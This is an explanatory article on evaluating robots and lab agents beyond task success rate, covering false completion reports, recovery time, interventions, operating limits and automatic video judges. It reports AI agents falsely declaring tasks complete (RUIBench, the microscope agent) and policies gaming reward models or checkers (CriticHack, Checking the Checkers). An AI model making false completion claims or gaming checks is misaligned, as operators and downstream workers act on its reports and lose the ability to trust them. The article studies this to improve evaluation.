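# Evaluating physical AI systems beyond task success: false success declarations, recovery time, human interventions and out-of-bounds actions

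## What a task success rate measures and what it leaves out

A physical AI system is a robot or other equipment in which a learned model chooses at least some of the actions. The system includes the controllers and safeguards around that model. Engineers have built such systems to pick goods from bins, fold shirts, load machines and operate microscopes. Before a factory or laboratory puts one into production, someone has to judge whether it works well enough. The usual measure is the task success rate, the share of attempts in which the system completed the task. Evaluators need this rate, but it covers only part of what the decision depends on.

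Humanoid robots from the California company Figure have loaded sheet-metal parts into welding fixtures at a BMW plant in Spartanburg. The fixtures are frames that hold the parts in place while another robot welds them. BMW Group announced that the robot had inserted parts during a trial of several weeks, and Assembly Magazine later put the total at more than 90,000 parts. Only one of the robots' targets was a success rate. They had to place 99 percent of parts accurately in each shift. The other targets were to load the parts within 37 seconds, finish the whole task within 84 seconds, and work through each shift without a human pausing or resetting them.

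A scanning tunneling microscope images single atoms with a sharp metal tip. An operator must first condition the tip by reshaping its end with voltage pulses or controlled contact with the sample. Nobody can observe the end of the tip directly, and the same pulse may sharpen it or ruin it. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had large language models condition the tip. Two runs produced usable tips in 71 and 116 minutes with no human message after the opening prompt, but other runs went less smoothly.

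### Who acts in a physical AI system

The loading arm follows a policy, a learned model that turns observations such as camera images into actions. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy also takes an instruction in words. In the real-robot experiments of *FineVLA* (2026), the policy receives an instruction and one frame from each of three cameras, and outputs a chunk of 50 successive actions for two arms and their grippers. A low-level controller runs 30 times a second and moves the joints towards the targets set by these actions. At one action per controller cycle, a chunk covers about 1.7 seconds of motion.

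The microscope is run by a robot agent instead of a policy. A robot agent is a general-purpose language or multimodal model that operates a machine through tool calls or programs. Cheng and colleagues' agent could read a parameter, set it, ramp it between two values or trigger a named action. A harness, the software between the model and the instrument, checked each call against a list of permitted operations, passed it on and returned the resulting measurements.

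In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents operate a simulated two-armed robot through tool calls and Python programs. The agents decided where to grasp and when to stop, while shared software computed joint angles, planned motions and executed them.

A safety controller enforces limits regardless of the commands the policy or agent sends. On a loading arm, it is usually a separate device that cuts power to the motors when someone opens the gate or presses the emergency stop. The microscope's operators did part of this job in the software harness by disabling the agent's access to the drive voltage of the motor that moves the tip across the sample. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) has no direct access to the instrument. It interprets results and selects measurements within limits that a researcher has approved.

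An episode is one attempt at a task, from start state to termination. For the arm, it begins with an empty fixture and a part in the rack, and ends when the system declares itself finished, time runs out or a person stops it. In the automated biology laboratory of *Words to World* (2026), a benchmark for language models, an episode begins when the harness sets up the liquids, devices and possible faults. The model then carries out one operation at a time and ends the experiment once it has checked the scientific objective. The harness hides the fault schedule and the exact target conditions from the model.

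### The success rate and its definition

The formula, as Wagh and Rudrasamudram (2026), in *FRAME*, give it, is

SR = N_success / N_total

so 90 completed episodes out of 100 make 90%. The difficulty lies in deciding what belongs in the numerator. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts an episode as a success if the success condition holds at any moment, so a part that sits correctly in the fixture for an instant and then slips out would count. Test software can also register successes that no policy earned. In one simulated benchmark, 5 of 200 scenes recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had meaningfully acted. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%, according to *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026). Laboratories add a further complication, because an instrument can carry out every command and still produce a scientifically invalid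 result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore calls for different evaluators for the two.

Even with a sound success criterion, a task success rate records only whether each episode succeeded. It leaves out what the system reported, how long its faults lasted, how much people helped, and which limits the system breached.

The system's report matters because people and other machines act on it. To verify the report, an evaluator needs an outcome check, which is a judgment of completion that does not rely on the system under test. Comparing the outcome with the report gives six possible cases.

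| Real outcome | System reports success | System reports failure | System makes no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | Correct success report | Underclaim | Unreported completion |
| Not completed | False success declaration | Correct failure report | Unreported failure |

The success rate uses only the row totals. Lyu and colleagues fill in the whole table, using a verifier that judges the physical outcome without telling the agent its verdict. The last column is separate because making no claim is neither honest nor dishonest. Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim in 70 of 75 attempts, and in 69 of those it had run into a budget limit. Every attempt by a VLA policy that outputs only joint commands would fall into that column unless other software added a completion signal. False success declarations are not rare either. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed completion at the end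 of 82.1% of its failed episodes.

The agent operating the microscope also made a false declaration. Cheng and colleagues deliberately bent a tip without telling the agent, which reported that it had resolved the atomic lattice. The operator looked at the image and rejected the claim. A log of commands would not have shown the outcome on this instrument. When the microscope's positioning motor jammed, the agent issued three commands of 2,000 steps each, but the tip moved only about 6.5 nanometres along the intended direction.

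A failed episode lowers the success rate by the same amount whether the line restarts in ten seconds or after two hours. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) partly addresses this by measuring the distribution of times to success, with unrecoverable failures counted as infinitely long. In its tests of robots moving objects between bins, the best policy took about seven times as long per operation as a person operating the same robot remotely. Arkhangelskiy also notes that production throughput depends on reset, recovery and intervention time outside the measured operations. Recovery time therefore has to be measured between episodes as well as within them.

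Human help can turn a failure into a success without showing in the final state. One microscope run ended without a usable tip after 222 minutes because the agent could find no clean patch of sample. A person then rotated the sample holder by 120 degrees, which no software command could do, and the agent reported success 29 minutes later. Evaluators could count this as one success, one failure or one of each, depending on their scoring rules. The robot evaluation protocol in *Habilis-β* (2026) typically runs a task cycle for an hour and records an intervention at every timeout and every stop by an operator that requires outside recovery. Public demonstrations are less strict, and TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* reports that some robots presented as autonomous have relied on human assistance or remote operation.

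A success rate leaves out out-of-bounds actions when the success criterion concerns only the final state. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) give an example from their own laboratory in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*. A robot had to put an energy bar on a wooden tray, and a run succeeded if the bar ended up on the tray and the tray on the table. Collisions with other items did not count as failures. Recording such events also takes suitable equipment. Wagh and Rudrasamudram programmed measures of collision rate and distance to obstacles but left them out of their results because their set-up had no contact or proximity sensing.

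### Two loaders at 90%

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, two loading arms, A and B, each run 100 episodes of 84 seconds, and each failed episode has one fault.

| | Loader A | Loader B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes completed, according to the outcome check | 90 | 90 |
| Failed episodes that the system reported as successes | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Mean time lost per fault, on top of the cycle | 1 minute | 12 minutes |
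| Human interventions | 4 | 35 |
| Episodes with an action outside the operating limits | 1 | 14 |

The cycles alone take 140 minutes. Faults add 10 minutes for Loader A, which seats 36 parts an hour, and 120 minutes for Loader B, which seats about 21.

Loader A recovered from six of its ten failures by dropping the part into a reject bin and continuing, and a person cleared the other four. Loader B needed a person after all ten of its failures. A person also nudged it 25 times during episodes that were counted as completed. If each nudge fell in a different episode, B completed only 65 of those 90 episodes without help. Kress-Gazit and colleagues define success rate over autonomous runs, which would exclude the episodes with nudges, but a check that only detects whether the part is seated can't identify them.

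Twelve of Loader B's 14 breaches could also have occurred in successful episodes, which ended with the part in place, for instance because the arm pressed harder than the fixture allows. If both systems correctly reported every completed episode, B's own log shows 98 successes and A's shows 90, so a buyer who compared the logs would choose B.

### The 2024 critique and practice since

The current form of the complaint about success rates comes from Kress-Gazit and colleagues at Cornell University and Toyota Research Institute, who observed that robot-learning papers commonly gave a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions, the success criterion or the kinds of failure. People can disagree even about what counts as success. When three members of the group watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate over the table, then set the cup down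 and tip it over, two called the run a failure and the third called it a success.

Their experiments show that a success rate leaves out where in a task a policy fails. In the energy-bar task, policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and policy B in 14 of 20, too close to rank them. But six of A's seven failures were failed grasps or early drops, while B picked up the bar every time and failed by taking it to the wrong place. These faults need different fixes. In a pancake task, a third policy flipped the pancake in all 23 runs but succeeded in only 4, because it had trouble lifting the pancake off the surface afterwards. A success rate can also go out of date. One shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from a set of starting positions, but failed all eight runs from the same positions after the laboratory was reorganised.

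Kress-Gazit and colleagues asked researchers to write down the success criterion in advance, match the starting conditions, keep the evaluator from knowing which policy is running, and describe the failures. They also proposed checklists of subgoals and formal rules that software can check against recorded motion. A rule can include a deadline, such as requiring one arm to pick up a dropped spatula within 10 seconds. They meant these methods to complement the success rate, and later evidence supports keeping that metric. *RoboEval* (2025) added measures of fluency, precision and coordination, and found that success rate still separated policies better than any other metric.

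Practice has changed unevenly since then. Arkhangelskiy's survey of 13 recent VLA papers found that most used 10 to 20 trials per condition and none gave confidence intervals. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) still reports success rate as its headline result, with 85% for inserting a control unit into a fixture. Other groups have taken up parts of the critique. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) includes a qualitative analysis of failures along with its overall results, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) provides statistical tests for graded scores.

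*SPECOLA* (2026) shows why partial scores alone may not be enough. A bowl-stacking benchmark gave all six failures of one policy the same partial score. When the evaluators scored each requirement separately, they found that two of the failures were opposites.

Much of this work describes in more detail how a robot moved and how far it got. Measures of completion claims, human interventions and recovery are newer and mostly come from separate sources. For example, CodeActionBench measures completion claims, and Habilis-β measures interventions. An evaluator who wants all of these measures for one robot has to combine tests from several sources.

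### Reliability and safety

Reliability means doing the job, and safety means not causing harm. A loader that freezes whenever a shadow crosses its camera may hurt nobody and still be useless, while one that seats 999 of every 1,000 parts may swing through the space where a worker reaches for rejects. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines safety as preventing, detecting and mitigating failures that can lead to physical harm, object damage, violations of specified constraints or states from which the task cannot recover. It counts reliability results as safety evidence only when they bear explicitly on a hazard, for example by showing that the system avoids an unsafe state. Reliability and safety can also conflict. A system that asks for less help looks more autonomous, but not asking for help it needs can make it less safe, as *Physical AI* (Gao,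 Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out. Each therefore needs its own evidence. Repeated episodes under realistic conditions show how often the loader does its job, but they show little about what happens when a hand enters the cell if no hand entered during the test. To test that, the evaluator has to identify the hazard, create it safely and measure whether the arm stops in time.

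## Why a false report of completion does more harm than a visible failure

When a loading arm reports that it has failed to seat a part, the line controller can hold the welding robot, let the arm try again or call a technician. These responses depend on the report. If the arm leaves the part a few millimetres off its locating pins but reports success, the controller releases the next step, the clamps close and the robot starts welding. The line then does more work on a bad part, whereas a reported failure would only have delayed production.

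A false report also ends the attempt while the error is still easy to fix. In *RUIBench*, a program written by Claude Code had a real robot place three dominoes without checking their spacing, then wrongly declared the task complete. Successful attempts in the same tests often involved placing an object, looking at it again and nudging it, which is no longer possible once the program declares the task complete.

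### How the error spreads

When a robot falsely reports that it has finished a step, the next machine acts as if that step were done. Kim and colleagues point out that an early error can have no visible effect until the robot handles a particular object later in the task. A technician looking for the cause will probably start at the step that stopped, which may have worked correctly.

In a laboratory, an unreported fault can enter the results as an ordinary measurement. The Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot common in academic laboratories, has no built-in way to check that liquid entered or left the tip. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) lists missing tips, air bubbles and partial dispenses among the faults that the robot's log does not flag. A well that received too little reagent may give only a weak signal. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026),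 an execution fault, a valid negative result and an ambiguous measurement can all produce the same low or missing response. If a model chooses the next experiment from the results so far, it learns from the bad value and bases further experiments on it.

A visible failure does limited damage because it blocks the runs after it. But calibration drift and contamination accumulate unnoticed across many runs, as *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) observes. Once someone discovers the fault, the laboratory has to work out which earlier results to discard.

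People act on reports too. Suppose a robot falsely reports that it has closed a valve and parked its arm. One technician opens the gate and another switches on the pump, whereas a failure message would have kept both waiting. Lockout procedures guard against this by requiring workers to isolate the energy supply and test the isolation before they start, and a robot's completion message does not replace that test.

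### Three Mile Island and a recent laboratory case

The best-documented case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, long before learned robot policies. A relief valve opened, as it should, when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, but it then failed to close and coolant escaped through it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other indications. The leak continued for more than two hours.

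The President's Commission reported that the plant had installed that light after the same kind of valve failure a year earlier. The light would have been correct whenever the valve obeyed its command, so staff had little reason to doubt it during ordinary operation. Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists the lack of a valve position indicator among the root causes and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy for the valve's actual position.

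The light was only one cause. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they feared the system was filling with water. The Commission concluded that full flow would have prevented damage to the core even with the valve stuck open. Training was also deficient, and more than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident. Still, isolating a stuck valve earlier can limit the harm. After a similar failure at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, staff shut a second valve in the line after about 20 minutes, and the incident had no serious consequences, though that reactor was running at only 9% power.

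Recent research papers on robots and laboratory automation seem to describe no comparable accident caused by a false completion report, although company records and news archives may hold one. The nearest recent case is a disputed scientific result from the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which used machine learning to plan syntheses and interpret what its robots had made. Its team reported 41 new inorganic compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days, but a later critique concluded that none of the materials was new, according to Chemistry World. Critics also questioned whether the diffraction data identified the compounds unambiguously.

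Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues then re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand. Their *Author Correction* confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of its 40 reported successes and removed the other four from the count as inconclusive. The platform may have been right about some or all of those four, but the published paper had counted them as successes until people rechecked the data.

### False labels in training data

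Many robot policies learn by imitating recorded episodes, and the robot's own success check often labels those episodes. An episode wrongly labeled a success then enters the training set as an example to copy. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) tested whether such episodes can be found afterwards. He disturbed the objects in two simulated tasks, kept 500 episodes per task that a simple check had passed, and compared the labels with the simulator's record of where the objects were.

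Joint velocities alone were enough to detect 97% of the false successes when one arm passed a cube to another, but only 65% when the arms inserted a peg. A detector that used the final camera image found 94% of the false insertions. Bedi treats the joint-velocity results as optimistic upper bounds because they depend on differences of about one part in a thousand, which real sensor noise would hide. Removing false successes from a data set later therefore generally requires images or some other view of the object, so a laboratory that kept only joint data may be unable to do it.

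False labels can also teach a policy to fail in a particular way. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of several, using feedback from a reward model that scores episodes from camera images. Most failed attempts achieved little and scored low, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored almost as well as opening the right one. In simulation, training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's true outcome instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

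The explanation starts from a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving far from its starting behaviour. The best policy under that penalty reweights each possible episode e by its score s:

p_new(e) ∝ p_old(e) × exp(s(e) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An outcome becomes more common if it scores better than the outcomes it can replace. About 69% of the initial policy's episodes were low-scoring failures of other kinds, so training could convert them into successes and wrong-drawer failures at the same time.

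The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, training on the reward model raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Someone looking only at the success rate would have approved the change. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced the reward model used in the main experiment, reports a similar problem with a competing model, RoboReward, which often gave the highest score to robots that had moved the wrong object.

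### What an unnoticed failure costs

A simple cost model shows when false reports should change the choice between two systems. Let p be the success rate and q the claimed-failure share, the fraction of failed episodes that end in a success declaration. If a visible failure costs v and an unnoticed one costs u, the expected cost per task is

C = (1 − p) × [(1 − q) × v + q × u]

In an invented example, system A completes 95% of its tasks but reports success in 80% of its failures. System B completes 90% of its tasks and reports success in 10% of its failures. A visible failure does 1 unit of harm, and an unnoticed failure does 20.

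| Per 100 tasks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 95 | 90 |
| Visible failures | 1 | 9 |
| Unnoticed failures | 4 | 1 |
| Total cost | 81 | 29 |

A therefore costs 0.81 per task and B 0.29, although A fails half as often. The ranking depends on u/v, the cost of an unnoticed failure divided by the cost of a visible one. Per 100 tasks, A has eight fewer visible failures but three more unnoticed ones, so the two systems cost the same when u/v is 8/3, or about 2.7. A is cheaper only when the ratio is lower than that. To estimate the ratio for a real production line, an evaluator would have to count the costs of scrap, rework, damage to later machines and the search for other affected products.

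The gap grows when a product passes through several steps. Suppose that staff correctly repair every visible failure before the product moves on, and that unnoticed errors occur independently with probability h at each of n steps. The share of finished products with at least one unnoticed error is

H = 1 − (1 − h)^n

When h is 4% for A and 1% for B, 34% of A's products and 10% of B's contain errors after ten steps. After twenty steps, the shares are 56% and 18%. The line also wastes work on products that are already defective. Over ten steps, A performs an average of 1.6 steps per product after the first error, and B performs 0.4.

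Real errors are rarely independent. A camera knocked out of position may cause the same false report on every part until someone notices. Some hidden errors also make a later step fail visibly, so fewer reach the end of the line, but the technician has a harder time finding the cause.

### When inspection is cheap

A false report costs little more than a visible failure if an inspection station directly after the step catches every error. Suppose it costs 1.5 units, with the extra half unit covering the delay until the station rejects the part. A then costs 0.07 units per task and B 0.105, so the buyer should prefer A. These figures exclude the station, which costs the same for both. Many factories already weigh or photograph parts between steps, and for them the success rate may be a reasonable guide.

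However, with the other costs unchanged, the inspection must catch about 94% of the unnoticed failures before A becomes the cheaper system. In an offline test in *RUIBench*, a fresh model that saw only the final images the robot agent had already received recognised 70% of one agent's false claims and 81% of another's. At 81%, A would still cost 0.21 per task, compared with 0.14 for B. With the camera-based detector in Bedi's simulated peg task, at 94%, the two systems would cost about the same.

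Some errors are barely visible on camera. When Setty and colleagues staged five partial dispenses of water in front of their monitoring camera, the default system caught none. A version that sent every case to a vision-language model caught one, with low confidence. Where inspection takes place also matters, because a test at the end of the line can keep a defective product from the customer but can't recover the work already put into it.

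### Completed tasks reported as failures

Failing to report a success also causes problems. If the arm seats a part but reports failure, someone walks over to check a correctly loaded fixture, or the arm tries to load a second part on top of the first. If the arm never reports that the task is finished, the next machine sits idle. Robot agents in *RUIBench* had up to 30 minutes to declare completion on tasks that a scripted controller finished in 38 seconds on average. Reaching the goal did not end the episode, so an agent that fails to recognise its own success can keep acting for the remaining time and undo the result.

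Checking software can also mark a completed task as failed. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) uses "silent failure" for cases where a benchmark withholds credit from a robot that completed the task by an unexpected but permitted route. Confusingly, Bedi and others use the same term for failures that pass as successes. Rejecting correct results removes good examples from training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of language-model training, found that this slows early learning and lowers final performance. Some models learned to get around the checker, for instance by answering in Chinese when it rejected correct answers in English.

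The harm depends mostly on whether the step can be repeated. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* proposes that laboratories label each operation as safe to repeat, possible to undo, or irreversible because it consumes the sample. Photographing a plate again does no harm, but dispensing a reagent again doubles the dose, so a needless retry turns a completed task into a failure.

In the example above, B has an advantage of 0.52 units per task. If each false report of failure adds a loss of 1 unit, B could report 58% of its completed tasks as failures before its total loss matched A's. If each false report instead leads to a repeat that ruins a sample unnoticed, a loss of 20 units, B's advantage disappears at 2.9%.

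## Setting success criteria, operating limits and an independent check of outcomes

The evaluator has to set the success criterion, operating limits, start conditions and outcome check before the first episode. An instruction such as "load the part" is too vague to score because it doesn't specify how far off its pins the part may sit, how long the arm may take, or whether the part counts as loaded if it slips a second after the gripper lets go. Anyone who settles these questions while watching the trials may favour the result they hope for.

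### From an instruction to a checkable end state

A success criterion describes a physical state that someone can measure. For the loading arm it might read as follows, with invented values. An episode succeeds if

- the part number matches the job and the part has no new dents
- both locating pins pass through their holes, and the gap under the part is at most 0.5 mm at each of three rest pads
- the gripper is open and the whole arm is outside the clamp zone
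- this state begins within 84 seconds of the start signal and lasts for two seconds before the clamps close.

The tolerance should come from the next step in production. Here 0.5 mm would be the largest gap at which the weld still passes inspection, regardless of the arm's accuracy. If the gap sensor can be wrong by 0.1 mm, the check should accept readings only up to 0.4 mm, so that a borderline part fails. The two-second hold rules out parts that sit correctly only for an instant. It has to finish before the clamps close, because the clamps can push a badly loaded part into place and hide the error.

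The success criterion must also be unmet when the episode starts. In simulation, objects may drop or slide before the policy acts, so *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) lets each scene settle for ten steps and then allows the policy at most 520 steps.

Time limits can affect many outcomes even when they seem generous. Arkhangelskiy allowed 30 seconds per item, about ten times what a person needed, and the policies still ran out of time in 64% to 89% of episodes. Outcome labels should therefore distinguish timeouts from dropped parts.

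Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the behaviour's designer write the success criterion and somebody else apply it, which makes gaps in the wording easier to find. Their improved criterion for the ice-pouring robot requires all the ice to reach the sink and the cup to return to the table without tipping over.

To prevent arguments later, the evaluator should also record human help separately from task completion and allow a verdict of "unclear". Recording help separately makes it possible to calculate both the share of tasks completed and the share completed without help from the same data. If 85 of 100 episodes pass, 7 fail and 8 are unclear, the evaluator should report the success rate as a range from 85% to 93%.

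### Operating limits and start conditions

The operating limits need a list of their own. The values below are again invented.

| Kind of limit | Loading arm | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Arm and part stay at least 200 mm from the gate | Joint positions and an overhead camera |
| Speed | At most 1 m/s, and 0.25 m/s within 100 mm of the fixture | Joint encoders, 100 readings a second |
| Force | At most 80 newtons between part and fixture | Force sensor under the fixture, 1,000 readings a second |
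| Settings | No change to clamp pressure or payload setting | Record of every write to the controller |
| Procedure | Arm enters the fixture only while the clamps are open | Clamp sensors and joint positions |
| Conditions | Three named part types, 15 to 30 °C, cell lights on | Part scanner, thermometer, light meter |

Each operating limit needs a number, a place of measurement and a sampling rate. A sensor that takes ten readings a second can miss a brief impact that a faster one records, so the two can give different counts of breaches for the same arm. The numbers should come from the risk assessment, the fixture drawing and the machine's data sheet. An evaluator who takes them from the arm's observed behaviour will approve whatever it already does. The record should include commands that the safety controller blocked, since an attempted breach is also an out-of-bounds action. Limits this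 exact can also be written as formal safety specifications that software can check.

The evaluator also has to state which start conditions are in scope, because small changes in them can affect the results. For the loader, these conditions include the part types, their position in the rack, the lighting and the position of each camera. The completion rate of one policy, GR00T, was 35.6% when Arkhangelskiy placed the external camera and the destination bin on opposite sides of the workspace, and 57.8% when they were on the same side. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements. Both policies always succeeded from three arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so the overall success rate depended on how often each arrangement came up.

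Image overlays or marks on the table help an evaluator repeat the same starting setup. Episodes that begin outside the stated conditions, such as with an unlisted part in the rack, belong in a separate count. In those episodes, the right response may be to refuse the task.

### Ways to check the outcome

| Check | What it registers | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sensor | Mass added or removed | A load cell per station and regular calibration | A crooked part weighs the same as a seated one |
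| Position sensor | Gap or location at chosen points | Several sensors and a mounting for each part type | Misses anything away from those points; a bent mounting shifts the reading |
| Electrical contact | Whether metal touches a pad | Low | Oil blocks the current; a stray metal chip completes the circuit |
| Blinded human raters | Appearance, damage, and anything they can handle or gauge | Staff time for every episode | Fatigue, disagreement, outcomes hidden from view |
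| Simulator state | Exact position of every simulated object | Very low per episode once the simulation exists | Faulty success rule; physics that differs from the real machine |
| Vision-language model as judge | Video frames and the written task | Low per verdict, plus human labels to test it | Misses fine contact; accuracy drops in unfamiliar settings |

For the loader, position sensors at the three pads are a good way to check the seating requirement, and a person can inspect for dents. Weighing is a better check for a pipetting robot. Fifty microlitres of water weigh about 50 milligrams, so a balance under the plate can detect a short dispense that no camera shows, although it can't identify which well received the liquid.

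Raters should be blinded to which system ran and, in this kind of evaluation, to what it reported. Blinding is hard to maintain with video. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, software picked the policy at random and the operator didn't know which one was running, but the person who later reviewed the recordings could recognise policies by how they moved. Arkhangelskiy plans to replace that review with weight sensors in the bins. Some recordings also don't show enough to judge the outcome. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), a study of automatic judges, a single person labelled 200 publicly shared robot videos and found the outcome unclear in 65.

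### Why the check must be independent

A success check that uses the same camera as the policy can repeat the policy's mistakes. If a knock shifts the camera so that everything appears four millimetres to the left, the policy will place the part four millimetres off. The part will still look correctly seated in the shifted image, so the policy and any check that uses that image will both classify the placement as correct.

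Related models also tend to make the same errors. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 13 models as judges of robot video. In pairs of different-sized Qwen3-VL models, both models misjudged 36% to 46% of the episodes that at least one of them misjudged. The overlap was smaller between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash (26%) and between GPT-4o and Gemma (29%). Part of the difference arises because weaker models make more errors, so their errors coincide more often by chance. A fresh model can catch some of an agent's false claims, as RUIBench found, but if it sees only the agent's images, it can't detect anything those images don't show.

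The robot's log is no better as the only source. In Bedi's simulated tasks, 238 of the 500 cube transfers that passed the robot's own check had failed, as had 159 of the 500 peg insertions. Bedi disturbed the tasks deliberately, so these shares don't predict ordinary error rates. On a real robot, a detector that Arkhangelskiy built on gripper data matched the operator's count of successes exactly in only 573 of 995 episodes. Toloka's *Measuring real-world performance in physical AI* argues that a log entry can show that an action was completed but not always that it was completed correctly. Toloka has an interest in this claim because it sells human verification, but the figures above support the claim.

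A command acknowledgement is even weaker evidence. It shows only that a controller received an instruction such as "close gripper". The acknowledgement stays in the log even if the air valve then fails to switch, the fingers don't move, or there is no part between them. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same defect. A measured finger position is better evidence, but the fingers may have closed on the wrong object.

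The system under test should have no access to the check's readings during the trial. If the policy also receives the pad sensors' readings, it may learn to press on the sensors instead of seating the part. If the production line already uses those sensors, the evaluator can remove a sample of parts and measure them with a separate gauge.

### How accurate are automatic judges of robot video?

Vision-language judges are attractive because they need no new hardware. Chen's open model, RoboJev, takes the written task and ten frames of an attempt, and returns a probability of success in about a quarter of a second. Computing costs about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, excluding video handling.

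Most studies report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge correctly recognises. Guessing scores 50%. Chen compared RoboJev with current general-purpose models on the SO-101, a low-cost arm, and on recordings from laboratories and set-ups that were not part of RoboJev's robot training.

| Judge | SO-101, 268 episodes | Other set-ups, 459 episodes |
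|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The table doesn't rank the models fairly, because the general-purpose models saw only four frames and Chen had looked at the test sets during development. The drop between the columns is more informative, because it affects every judge, including those Chen did not train. Some of the drop may come from wrong labels. Navasardyan and colleagues used what appears to be part of the same collection and found no record that anyone had verified its labels.

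In their own test of 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. It scored 89% on moving objects between bins, where the result is easy to see. On assembly tasks that depend on close contact, none of the 13 judges exceeded 60%. They would probably also do poorly on the loading arm, whose worst failures leave a part a few millimetres off its pins. Some of the judges were older models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better. Both GPT-6 models in Chen's study scored 96% on 80 episodes of placing a ring on a peg and unclipping a cable, although those outcomes are probably easier to see than a small gap under sheet metal.

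Judges also err in different directions. Navasardyan and colleagues read one model's reasoning and found that it often identified an ambiguity but still concluded that the task had succeeded. In one case, the model answered "success" when grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera but two other views showed them on the table. The judge in *OSCAR* (2026), by contrast, was too strict. On 100 real clips, it recognised 45 of 50 failures but only 33 of 50 successes. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) reports that in simulation, where the true state is known exactly, GPT-5.4 matched the outcome in 81.6% of 256 clips.

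A judge can have high accuracy and still be useless. RoboFAC-7B, a specialised model, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which about 80% of the episodes were failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues gave it 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled 58 of the 60 episodes as failures. An evaluator should ask how often a judge mistakes failures for successes and successes for failures, and measure both rates on the robot in question. Cropping the video to the area that determines the outcome can help a little, and raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by 2.3 points.

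### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

If the evaluator knows how often a judge errs, simple algebra gives a better estimate of the true failure rate. Sensitivity is the share of failed episodes that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of completed episodes that it passes. The flagged episodes consist of detected failures and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

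Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 flags 12% of the loader's episodes as failed. Then

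true rate = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85 ≈ 8.2%

About 82 of 1,000 episodes failed. The judge flagged 120 episodes, correctly for 74 of the failures and wrongly for 46 of the 918 completed episodes. The correction fixes the total number of failures but doesn't identify the 46 false alarms, so an evaluator who needs the right verdict for each episode still has to inspect the flagged episodes.

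Studies often define sensitivity for successes instead, as *OSCAR* does, and confusing the two definitions can cause a large error. When sensitivity is defined for failures, that judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.66. If a robot fails 10% of its tasks, the judge would flag 39.6% of all tasks as failures. The formula corrects this to 10%, but it gives 53% if the two values are swapped.

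The error rates come from a calibration set of episodes that have both a judge's verdict and a trusted outcome, so they are estimates too. With f for the observed rate, t for the corrected rate, a for sensitivity and b for specificity, the approximate variance of the result is

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

where n is the number of judged episodes and the calibration set contains m₀ completed and m₁ failed ones. For 1,000 judged episodes and a calibration set of 100 of each kind, Lee and colleagues' method, which adds small-sample adjustments, gives a 95% interval from 1.5% to 12.8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most episodes are completed ones. Checking another 300 completed episodes narrows the interval to between 4.8% and 11.6%, if the measured specificity stays the same.

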